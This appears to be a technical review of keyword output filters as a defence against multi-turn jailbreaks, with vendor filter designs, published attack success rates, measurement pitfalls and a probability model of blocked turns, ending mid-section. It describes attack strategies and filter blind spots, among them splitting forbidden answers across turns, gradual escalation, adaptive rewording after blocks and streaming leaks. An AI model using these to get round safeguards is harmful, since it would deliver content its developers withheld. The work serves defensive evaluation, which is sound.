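# Effectiveness of keyword-based output filters against multi-turn jailbreak attacks on language models

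## Keyword output filters and multi-turn jailbreaks

A keyword output filter is a program outside a language model that checks each of the model's replies against a list of forbidden words, phrases or patterns. If it finds a match, it withholds or edits the reply before it reaches the user. Operators of online forums and chat rooms used word filters to moderate users' messages before there were chatbots built on large language models. Several companies that sell access to language models now offer such filters as a ready-made setting.

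A jailbreak is an attempt to obtain content that a model's developer has trained it to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user makes that attempt over several exchanges in one conversation. No known study measures how much a keyword output filter reduces harmful replies in these conversations by applying a word list to the output over many turns and counting the harmful replies from each model. The evidence comes from experiments that share some of these features.

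### The path of one message

Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot. An input filter first checks the message and can reject it before the model processes anything. If the message passes, the application adds it to the conversation so far and sends the whole conversation to the model. The model generates a reply, the output filter checks it, and the customer sees it if it passes.

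The model itself is a barrier because it is trained to refuse some requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, lists refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors on the model's reasoning as the measures that developers combine. A harmful reply therefore reaches the user only if every layer in its way fails.

Products differ in where they let a customer place a filter. Microsoft's Foundry service can filter the user's input, the final output and, for models that operate other software, the call to a tool and the tool's response. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, a component for a gateway between applications and models, lets administrators check requests, responses or both. A catch rate (the share of harmful messages that a filter stops) measured for an input filter does not apply to an output filter, or vice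 versa, because the attacker chooses the words of the input but has only indirect control over the model's words.

### Matching the text and acting on a match

The filter usually begins by normalising the text, which means removing differences that should not affect matching. For example, converting "Secret" and "secret" to lower case makes them identical. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* ignores case by default, while Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* lets the administrator decide for each keyword. Stream, whose filter serves chat between people, goes further with word lists that ignore adjacent punctuation and can recognise plurals and "leet speak", in which digits replace letters.

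The filter then compares the text with its list of entries. Under whole-word matching, the entry "house" matches "House," at the end of a clause but not "greenhouse." Under substring matching, it matches those five letters anywhere, so it catches "houses" but also blocks harmless mentions of greenhouses. A regular expression describes a family of strings, such as any four digits followed by a hyphen, so one entry can cover many spellings if somebody foresaw them. All these rules are forms of literal matching because they test only which characters occur in a text, not what it means.

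The word filter in Amazon's Bedrock service checks both prompts and replies for exact matches, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Customers can enter up to 10,000 items of no more than three words each and can also switch on a profanity list that Amazon maintains. Microsoft also allows 10,000 terms in a list, but each can be up to 1,000 characters long and can be either an exact string or a regular expression. Customers attach separate lists to prompts and replies, and a new term takes about five minutes to take effect.

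AWS suggests its word list for profanity, offensive content and competitors' names. Microsoft recommends its list for terms specific to a customer's own use and considers its other content filters, which use trained classifiers to classify text by meaning, enough for most moderation. Neither company presents its list as a defence against jailbreaks. Cloudera's sample list includes the word "jailbreak", with an instruction to reject the request, but such a rule detects an attacker's phrasing and has little to do with the model's output.

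After a match, the filter has to do something, and the options differ a good deal in how much they stop:

- **Redact.** The filter removes the matched word and lets the rest through. Cloudera's masking mode puts asterisks in its place, and TrueFoundry's default is a bracketed label. A set of instructions with one noun missing may still be a usable set of instructions.
- **Replace.** The user receives a fixed message in place of the whole reply. This is Bedrock's blocking action. Its alternative setting reports the match and changes nothing, which lets an administrator see what a list would have caught before enforcing it.
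- **Cut off.** Microsoft's service stops the reply at the match and marks it as filtered. A match in the prompt has a different effect: the application receives an error and no reply at all.

These actions apply to a single message, so developers must also decide whether the conversation continues. Under *block and continue*, the filter withholds one reply and the user may write again. Under *block and end*, the first match closes the conversation. The blocking actions that AWS and Microsoft document amount to block and continue, so a developer who wants block and end has to build it into the application.

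A reply still exists after a filter blocks it. AWS warns customers that blocked content can appear as plain text in their logs unless they turn that logging off. Microsoft's sample of a blocked reply lists 75 completion tokens, the word fragments that the model produced, beside a message with no text. It is therefore useful to count *generated* harmful turns, in which the model writes a harmful reply, separately from *delivered* harmful turns, in which that reply gets past the filter to the user. A keyword filter on the output directly affects only the number of delivered harmful turns.

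### Streaming and the conversation history

Two design choices make little difference in a single exchange and a large one over twenty.

Most chatbots display a reply as the model generates it. A filter can instead hold the reply until it is complete, so that a listed word in the last sentence blocks the whole reply, but the user then has to wait. If the filter checks the text as it streams, everything before the listed word may already be on the screen when the match occurs, as users of some public chatbots have seen. When entries are at most three words long, delaying the stream by a few words can keep the listed phrase from appearing, but most of the text before it is still shown. Over many turns, an attacker can collect these fragments. The point at which each reply breaks off also gives an adaptive attacker, one who changes approach after seeing what the filter blocked, a rough idea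 of what caused the match.

The other choice is what the model receives on the next turn. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, write the history before reply *t* as

*h<sub>t</sub>* = (*q*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *q<sub>t</sub>*),

where each *q* is what the user sends and each *r* is the model's reply. The model's next reply depends on all of it. An output filter adds a third quantity to this scheme, the text *d<sub>t</sub>* that the user actually receives. In most turns *d<sub>t</sub>* and *r<sub>t</sub>* are the same. After a block they differ, and the application has to put one or the other into the history.

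If the application keeps *r<sub>t</sub>*, the model continues from a harmful answer that the user never saw. A later reply can restate that answer in wording the list does not match, in which case the block has only delayed the content by a turn. If the application keeps *d<sub>t</sub>*, the model receives a refusal notice in place of its answer and has no harmful text of its own to build on. An application that simply stores what Bedrock returns will store the replacement message, which is the safer option. Because models can take in only a limited amount of text, applications shorten or summarise the older turns of long conversations. If the application writes its summary from the unfiltered replies, the withheld content can return through the summary.

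### What makes an attack multi-turn

In a multi-turn jailbreak, earlier exchanges contribute to the attack. Li and colleagues use the term multi-turn interaction only for cases in which the model's behaviour depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones, and they exclude independent prompts that merely share a topic. Someone who tries a different wording in each of fifty new chats is making fifty single-turn attempts.

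Multi-turn jailbreaks can elicit forbidden content while leaving little trace in any one message. A user can divide a forbidden answer into parts that could each appear in a textbook and are harmful only in combination. A conversation can also move in small steps, so that each reply differs little from the one before but the last is far from the first. Speakers also tend to stop naming a subject once it is understood, so a model may write "it" in its fourth reply where it used the noun in its second. A filter that examines replies one at a time has the least evidence in these cases.

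*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) measured how often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed against 15 closed models from five developers. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells a product for protecting AI systems. They tested 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt from one turn to the next. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's objective, ranged across models from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks and from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts.

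| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The last row shows that using many turns does not help the attacker against every model. All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The choice of model mattered more than the attacker's general approach. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five families, with average success rates ranging from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Models whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up a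 trained model) are no safer. In an earlier test of eight such models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones.

These figures describe models without a content filter, so they count what the models generated and show how much a filter would have had to stop. However, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, introducing Cisco's public ranking of models, noted that some cloud providers enforce built-in filters that a tester cannot disable. Conley and Chang also chose their prompts partly because they were hard to resist, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

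The models in the table are now a generation old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports how often a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds against current models. In November 2026, the rates were 1.4% (chemical) and 2.9% (biological) for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can't be compared directly with Cisco's, because Gray Swan mixes single-turn and multi-turn attacks and tests a much narrower range of content. A low success rate per attempt can still produce many successes. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, 2.8% of the 5.7 million user messages obtained a break, for a total of 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved at least one.

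### Five replies and two forbidden words

An invented case shows how the filter's action changes the count. A bakery's chatbot must not reveal the recipe for the house cake, which depends on two made-up ingredients, *tervane* and *oskelt*. Both words are on the output filter's list, and the filter matches whole words. It holds each reply back until the reply is complete, then withholds all of it if there is a match. Any reply that reveals part of the recipe counts as harmful. A customer gets five replies.

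| Reply | Content | Harmful | Listed word | Block and continue | Block and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening hours | No | None | Delivered | Delivered |
| 2 | Describes the secret spice without naming it | Yes | None | Delivered | Delivered |
| 3 | Gives the quantity of tervane | Yes | *tervane* | Withheld | Withheld, conversation closes |
| 4 | Explains how long to soak "it" | Yes | None | Delivered | Never reached |
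| 5 | Names oskelt as the glaze | Yes | *oskelt* | Withheld | Never reached |

The model generates four harmful replies, and the list matches two of them. Block and continue delivers the other two, replies 2 and 4. Block and end delivers only reply 2. Both columns use the same list and matching rule, but block and end halves the number of harmful replies the customer receives because it ends the conversation before reply 4, which the list could not have caught.

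In general, block and continue delivers every harmful reply without a listed word, while block and end delivers only the harmful replies that come before the first match. On the same sequence of replies, block and end therefore never delivers more harmful replies than block and continue. How many fewer it delivers depends on where the first match comes. If *tervane* had appeared in reply 2, the customer would have learned nothing under block and end. If the only listed word had been in reply 5, both policies would have delivered three harmful replies.

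Ending the conversation harms other customers. Suppose the bakery is on Tervane Street. Every request for the address then produces a false positive, a harmless reply that the filter blocks. Under block and continue, the customer loses one answer but can ask about something else, whereas block and end stops the whole conversation.

The table also assumes that the five replies are fixed, as in a *replay test*, where a tester applies a filter to a recorded conversation. In a *live test*, the filter runs during the conversation, so block and end would stop the model after reply 3, and it would generate two harmful turns instead of four. Under block and continue, the customer would see that reply 3 was missing and might ask again in another way, and the model would answer from a history that the block had changed. Replies 4 and 5 could then be better or worse than the recorded ones.

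## Counting harmful turns across models

The bakery example counted every harmful reply, but most published jailbreak tests record only whether a conversation produced at least one. Whether a filter appears to work can depend on the choice of measure.

### Five measures of one conversation

In an invented conversation of ten replies, replies 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10 are harmful. A keyword output filter withholds replies 3 and 6 and lets the conversation continue. The tester gives reply 7 a severity of 1 because it contains complete instructions, and gives each of the other harmful replies 0.2 because they contain fragments.

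| Measure | Generated by the model | Delivered to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack (at least one harmful reply) | Yes | Yes |
| First harmful turn | 2 | 2 |
| Number of harmful turns | 6 | 4 |
| Longest unbroken run of harmful turns | 3 | 1 |
| Severity-weighted count | 2.0 | 1.6 |

This filter doesn't change the attack success rate, which depends only on the first row. It removes a third of the harmful turns but only a fifth of the severity, because it misses the worst reply. It also breaks up the run from reply 5 to reply 7, which matters if the attacker needs several answers in a row.

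In symbols, let *y<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if reply *t* is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *b<sub>t</sub>* be 1 if the filter withholds that reply. Over a conversation of *T* turns,

generated harmful turns = Σ *y<sub>t</sub>*,  delivered harmful turns = Σ *y<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *b<sub>t</sub>*).

The right measure depends on the harm. If one reply can do the damage, as with working malware, the success rate is close to what an operator cares about. If the damage grows with volume, as when someone wants fifty abusive messages, the number of delivered turns is more useful. Severity weights are a matter of judgement, and a tester who gave each fragment 0.5 would get a different result from the same conversation. None of the five measures detects repetition. A model that states the same forbidden fact in four replies has produced four harmful turns.

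Definitions of success also vary. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, counts a request as successful if at least one reply scores 4 or more on a five-point harm scale within the turn limit. In the attacks that *D-Judge* (2026) describes, success requires the maximum score. An attack whose most harmful reply scores 4 therefore counts as successful only under the first definition.

The first harmful turn can be studied with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use for the time until an event. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of safety training for models that handle images and text, estimates the share of dialogues that are still safe after each turn. For each turn, it divides the number of dialogues that fail by the number that were still safe before it, then subtracts the result from 1. It multiplies the resulting fractions together to get the share still safe.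 If 5 of 50 dialogues fail on turn one and 9 of the remaining 45 fail on turn two, that share is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A dialogue that lasts all ten turns without a failure is "censored", meaning that its first failure, if any, would come after the test ended.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, count attack plans instead of turns. Their attacker tries up to ten plans of up to ten turns each against a model that can operate software tools. For each *s* from 1 to 10, they calculate the share of requests that succeed within *s* plans, then add up the ten shares. Suppose the attacker succeeds on 60% of requests against each of two models. The sum is 6.0 if every success comes on the first plan and 0.6 if every success comes on the tenth. The measure therefore separates models that fail on early plans from those that fail only on later ones, which a plain success rate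 cannot do. However, the attacker moves on to the next request after a success, so the measure does not show what the model would have done next.

### ADVERSA and the first success

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) scored every reply in a conversation, so harmful turns can be counted. The test ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each pairing of five forbidden objectives with three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). A fourth model was trained to play the attacker. The three tested models also served as judges, rating each reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (complete and directly usable content). A reply counted as a jailbreak if its median score was at least 4, meaning that at least two of the three judges gave it 4 or more.

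Four conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. Three came in round one, and every judge scored them 5. The fourth came in round two, after GPT-5.2 had refused the first request. Owiredu-Ashley infers that the opening message may matter more than persistence, at least for these objectives and models.

Each conversation ended at the first jailbreak, after two consecutive rounds in which the attacker model refused to attack, or after ten rounds, so none could contain more than one harmful turn. A model that would have complied once and then refused would therefore have the same count as one that would have complied in all ten rounds. The four jailbroken conversations lasted a total of five rounds out of a possible 40. Had they continued for the remaining 35, the total number of harmful turns could have been anywhere from 4 to 39.

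The rule also affects the average scores for later rounds, which fell or stayed flat for all three models. After round two, only the eleven conversations without a jailbreak remained, so those averages describe conversations where the model had already resisted. Scores in these conversations settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. It is unknown whether a model that had just complied would also have returned to refusing.

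Fifteen conversations is a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 26.7% would run from about 8% to 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 was jailbroken twice and the other models once each, which is almost no evidence of which model is safer. Owiredu-Ashley warns against treating the rates as stable properties of the models.

In earlier trials of 30 turns, the attacker began to drift from its objective after about 15 turns and ended up thanking the other model for its insights. A low count of harmful turns in a longer test might therefore only mean that the attacker had stopped attacking. The attacker also refused to write an attack in three rounds, all against Gemini. Owiredu-Ashley counts the refusals as a loss of 3 of 10 possible attack turns, but the reported average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations implies 41 rounds, so the loss was about 7%.

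Models do not always fail early, either. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten models that play characters for users who want company. Among the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 16.42% did so on the first turn and 43.56% only after the third, so a test that ended after three turns would have missed those later failures.

### What happens after the first harmful reply

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) kept scoring replies after the first unsafe one. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons, while a second copy of each model played a persistent user. Their longest conversations have a "depth" of 101, which counts messages from both sides, so each contains 51 replies.

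Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and request. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first. The models became more likely to give an unsafe reply as the conversation went on, although two requests and one automatic classifier are a narrow basis for generalising about models.

Adding up the rates at each turn on a curve of this kind gives the average number of harmful turns per conversation. If 10% of first replies, 30% of second replies and 50% of third replies are harmful, the average three-turn conversation has 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9 harmful turns. The sum is correct even if one harmful reply makes the next more likely. It doesn't show how harmful turns are distributed across conversations, since an average of 0.9 could come from many conversations with one harmful turn or fewer with three.

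Counting harmful turns requires published results for each turn of each conversation, which Jamil and Schmitt (2026) provide for eight models in *TAF-MED*. Their simulated user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medication, then asks twice more in different words. These three messages are the same for every model. A reply counts as unsafe if it gives guidance the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose. This is a milder test than a jailbreak because the user doesn't adapt to the replies. Each model had 500 conversations, and the last two columns of the table below come from Jamil and Schmitt's counts of every sequence of labels.

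| Model | Unsafe first reply | At least one unsafe reply | Unsafe replies per conversation | All three replies unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 0.53 | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 0.78 | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 1.07 | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 1.42 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 1.66 | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 1.69 | 21.2% |
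| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 2.22 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 2.03 | 24.2% |

The models produced 5,697 unsafe replies in 2,864 conversations, each three turns long. A test that stopped at the first unsafe reply in each conversation would have missed 2,833 of these replies, almost half the total.

The choice of measure also changes which model is worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave at least one unsafe reply in nearly every conversation, so it had the highest attack success rate. Llama 4 Maverick gave more unsafe replies in total and was more than twice as likely to be unsafe on all three turns. Its first reply was unsafe much more often, whereas Gemini usually refused once and then complied.

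Of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 had a fully safe third reply, so a tester can't fill in the missing turns of a study like ADVERSA by assuming that a model keeps complying once it has started.

### Replay tests and live tests

A replay test applies the filter to recorded conversations and takes little compute. The replies are the same with and without the filter, so any difference in delivered harmful turns is due to the filter. The tester can try twenty word lists on one set of recordings. However, the recordings must continue past the first harmful reply. ADVERSA's four jailbroken conversations stop there, so a tester could use them only to check whether a list catches those four replies, not any that might have followed.

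A replay does not show how the participants would react to a block, because the recorded user carries on as if the answer had arrived. The attackers in *D-Judge* use one model to score each reply and another to rewrite the request after a refusal or a poor score. They retry the same turn until the score improves or they run out of retries. A blocked reply would trigger the same process.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published attack methods under a common limit on messages and required three judges to agree on each success. Two of the methods adapt each message to the model's previous reply, and the other three plan their messages in advance. The two adaptive methods had the highest success rates against all four models tested. Against GPT-5, they reached 18.3% and 25.2%, while the planned methods reached between 7.6% and 11.3%. The methods differ in other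 ways too, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. If adaptation explains much of the gap, a replay makes a filter seem more effective than it would be against a person trying to get round it.

A replay can also underestimate a filter's benefit. In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran, the user's messages became safer over time while the model's replies became less safe. They suggest that the model was building on its own earlier concessions, though they caution that their classifier may have labeled indirect requests as safe. If they are right, a filter that keeps a harmful reply out of the conversation history could prevent some later ones. A replay would miss this benefit because the later replies are already recorded.

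Live tests include both reactions, but their results vary by chance. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so even two runs without a filter will differ, and the tester needs many runs to separate the filter's effect from that noise. The results also depend on the attacker, since a filter that stops a clumsy attacker may do little against a skilled one. The tester must also record the withheld replies to tell whether the filter blocked more or the model generated less.

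Jamil and Schmitt fixed the user's messages but let each model answer from its own earlier replies. Adding a filter to this design would be a compromise, since it would show how blocking a reply changes the model's later behaviour but not how it changes the attacker's.

### Extra turns and extra attempts

After "block and end" closes a conversation, the attacker can usually open another. How much closing the conversation helps depends on whether a long conversation gives the attacker an advantage over the same number of fresh attempts.

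Comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn success rates are rarely conclusive, because the multi-turn attacker sends more messages. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn test conversations, reports that success rates rise when a request extends over more turns, by up to 44.8% for the kinds of content that single prompts obtained least often. Both types of attack had one attempt, but a multi-turn attempt could include up to six messages.

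In Conley and Chang's results for GPT-5.4, single prompts succeeded 2.74% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.68%. A difference in the number of messages could account for much of this gap. If each single prompt had an independent 2.74% chance of success, ten of them would produce at least one success in 1 − (1 − 0.0274)<sup>10</sup>, or about 24%, of cases. Real retries would succeed less often, because a model refuses some requests every time. The calculation shows only that a ninefold gap need not come from an effect specific to conversation.

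Zhang and colleagues measured how much success depends on the number of tries. They first ran each attack with the resources its inventors had given it, which allowed up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and another's from 56.6% to 31.8%, while a third's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Repeated tries evidently account for much of the success of some multi-turn methods but not others.

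Blocking a reply and ending the conversation does little to hinder an attacker if turns act mainly as extra attempts. If the harmful reply depends on earlier turns, the attacker has to rebuild that history each time, so ending the conversation hinders them more than a per-conversation count suggests. A fair test would give every attacker the same total number of messages, let them restart whenever they like, and count the harmful turns that reach them per hundred messages.

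### A baseline for each model

A filter can only remove harmful turns that the model generates. Suppose one model averages 6 harmful turns per conversation without a filter and 3 with it, while another goes from 0.4 to 0.2. Both reductions are 50%, but the filter removes 3 harmful turns per conversation from the first model and 0.2 from the second. Reporting only the percentage hides this difference, while reporting only the number removed makes the filter look nearly useless on the safer model.

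If a filter stopped half of the unsafe replies from each model in Jamil and Schmitt's test, Llama 4 Maverick would still deliver 1.11 per conversation, about twice as many as Grok 4.3 with no filter. An operator choosing between a safer model and a better word list needs to know each model's count of unsafe replies without a filter, as well as the filter's catch rate.

Pooling the models can hide a filter's complete failure on one of them. If the first model goes from 6 to 3 and the second stays at 0.4, the combined total falls 47%, from 6.4 to 3.4. This could easily happen with literal matching, because models describe the same thing in different words and a keyword list compiled from one model's replies may not fit another's.

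Each model therefore needs its own baseline, with the same requests, turn limit and judge as the filtered run. Matching the requests also makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two paired averages as

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 · SE<sub>A</sub> · SE<sub>B</sub> · *r*),

where SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> are the standard errors of the two averages and *r* is the correlation between the paired scores. Miller uses it to compare two models on the same questions, but it works equally well for one model with and without a filter. If both averages have a standard error of 0.3 harmful turns, the difference between unrelated samples has a standard error of 0.42. If the tester uses the same requests in both runs and the counts have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.19.

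In a live test, running each request several times also helps, because averaging the results reduces the noise from the models' random word choice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this averaging can let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller.

### Five hundred turns can be worth 109

Turns in a conversation share a topic, a user and a history, so the result of one helps predict the next. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, Claude Opus 4.6's third reply was unsafe in 59% of conversations where its second was unsafe (153 of 260) and in 8% of those where its second was not (20 of 240). The correlation between turns, averaged over the three pairs, is about 0.40.

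*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the common mistake of pooling all turns as if they were independent. Turns in the same conversation are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent turns. The usual correction divides the number of turns by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the average correlation between them. With 50 conversations of ten turns and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the 500 turns carry about as much information as 109 independent ones.

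If 30% of those turns are harmful, the naive 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4 percentage points, and the corrected interval is plus or minus 8.6 points. If a filter appeared to cut the rate from 30% to 24%, the difference could therefore be sampling noise.

Making conversations longer adds little precision. At the same correlation, 2,500 turns from fifty 50-turn conversations give only as much precision as about 121 independent turns, while 2,500 turns from 250 ten-turn conversations give as much as about 543. Distant turns are probably less correlated than neighbouring ones, which would make long conversations somewhat more informative than these estimates imply, but testers who want more precision should still add conversations before adding turns.

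Miller found effects of similar size in tests where several questions share a passage. On one reading test, the standard error was 1.34 with a correction for the shared passages and 0.44 without it.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per conversation, such as its count of delivered harmful turns, and treat conversations as the observations. Even then, conversations about the same forbidden request tend to have similar outcomes. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, which is enough to describe how a model handles their two requests but provides very little evidence of how it would handle a third.

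### Errors by the judge

All of these counts depend on a person or program judging which replies are harmful. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show that these judgments can be badly wrong. They sent 250 single-turn prompts to each of seven small open-weight models, tried a keyword blacklist on a subset, and scored the main results with two automatic judges. One was a rule that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a listed refusal phrase or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. The other was a language model that classified each reply by its content.

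| Model | Phrase-matching judge | Content judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% |

The newer Llama model appeared more than twice as vulnerable as the older one under the phrase-matching judge, but about equally vulnerable under the content judge. Most of the false gap arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so the rule counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful attacks. Removing those 49 would lower its attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%. The length rule added further errors, because many replies in which a model had failed to understand an encoded request were longer than 50 characters.

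This kind of mistake would repeat in a multi-turn test because a model tends to refuse in the same style throughout a conversation. Ten refusals with curly apostrophes could be counted as ten consecutive harmful turns.

The content judge is not a reliable reference either. It read only the first 500 characters of each reply, and Niloy and Rahaman have not validated it against human labels. It was also a version of Phi-4, one of the seven models tested. Across all models, it rated 29.1% of replies as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful, so counting partial answers makes the harmful rate about eleven times higher. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

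Requiring judges to agree can lower a success rate just as sharply. Zhang and colleagues rescored successful attacks on GPT-4o, counting only those that three judges agreed on. One method's rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% and another's from 87.9% to 72.6%. The original rates were similar only because the methods' inventors had used different judges.

As conversations get longer, a judge's small errors affect the attack success rate and the average count of harmful turns differently. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 18% in a conversation of ten harmless replies and 64% in one of 50, so the attack success rate would rise with conversation length even if the model never failed. The average count of harmful turns would be too high by only 0.2 with ten replies and by 1 with 50.

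The counts also depend on how much of the conversation the judge sees. In ADVERSA, each judge saw only the current reply, so it could miss content that is harmful only in combination with earlier replies. Jamil and Schmitt's judge, GPT-4o, received the conversation up to that point. Two physicians labelled 1,200 of the replies without seeing the judge's labels and then settled their disagreements. The judge wrongly called 2 of 570 safe replies unsafe and missed 51 of 582 unsafe ones, which makes the counts in the table above slightly too low.

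Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for such a check, because the judge will repeat errors such as misreading a curly apostrophe. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

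## What theory predicts for literal matching

The multi-turn counts above come from models with no keyword filter on their output. A simple probability model can predict how a filter would change those counts, and in that model the change depends on more than the word list's average catch rate.

### Expected harm with a fixed catch rate

Suppose a conversation has *T* replies, each harmful with probability *h*, and the filter catches each harmful reply with probability *c*. For now, assume that turns are independent, that a block does not change what the model writes next, and that the filter never blocks a harmless reply. Without a filter, the user receives *Th* harmful replies on average.

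Under block and continue, each turn delivers a harmful reply with probability *h*(1 − *c*), so over the whole conversation

expected delivered harmful turns = *Th*(1 − *c*).

Under block and end, turn *t* takes place only if the filter caught nothing in the *t* − 1 turns before it. It makes a catch in any one turn with probability *hc*, so the conversation is still open at turn *t* with probability (1 − *hc*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Multiplying this by *h*(1 − *c*) and adding up the turns gives a geometric series, whose sum is

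expected delivered harmful turns = ((1 − *c*)/*c*) · (1 − (1 − *hc*)<sup>*T*</sup>).

With *T* = 10, *h* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the user would receive 6 harmful replies without a filter, 3 under block and continue, and about 0.97 under block and end.

Under block and end, the average number of harmful replies that get through rises toward a limit of (1 − *c*)/*c* as the conversation gets longer, whatever the value of *h*. This limit is the average number of misses before the first catch. A filter that catches half of harmful replies lets through at most one per conversation on average, even over a thousand turns, and one that catches a tenth lets through at most nine.

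Under block and continue, the chance that the user receives at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − *h*(1 − *c*))<sup>*T*</sup>. Under block and end, the user receives one only if the model produces a harmful reply and the filter misses the first one, so the chance is (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>). In the table, *T* = 10 and *h* = 0.6 throughout.

| Catch rate | Delivered, block and continue | Delivered, block and end | At least one, block and continue | At least one, block and end |
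|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 2.89 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.97 | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 0.25 | 72% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 26% | 5% |

Under block and continue, a filter that stops 80% of harmful replies therefore still leaves the attacker a 72% chance of getting at least one. If a single reply can do the damage, the drop from 6 harmful replies to 1.2 overstates how well the filter protects.

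When harmful replies are rare, their expected number also limits the chance that any occur. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses the union bound, by which the chance of at least one unsafe reply is no greater than the sum of the chances at each turn. If 0.1% of turns deliver a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 50 turns is at most 5%. The bound holds even if each reply depends on all the earlier ones.

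A similar calculation shows how false positives affect ordinary customers. If a filter wrongly matches 1% of harmless replies, a customer who receives 20 replies loses 0.2 of them on average under block and continue, and has an 18% chance of losing the conversation under block and end.

In practice, *h* varies between requests and over time. Talokar and colleagues' statistical model of how soon an attack succeeds gives each harmful request its own baseline risk, which can rise or fall with each new plan of attack. Under block and continue, the expected count becomes the sum of *h<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *c<sub>t</sub>*) over the turns.

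### When misses cluster

Independence matters much more under block and end. Suppose that half of all conversations always use listed words in their harmful replies and the other half never do. The average catch rate is still 0.5. In the first half, the filter catches every harmful reply, so the user receives none. In the second half, it catches nothing, so no conversation ends early and the user receives all 6 harmful replies. The average is 3.0, the same as under block and continue.

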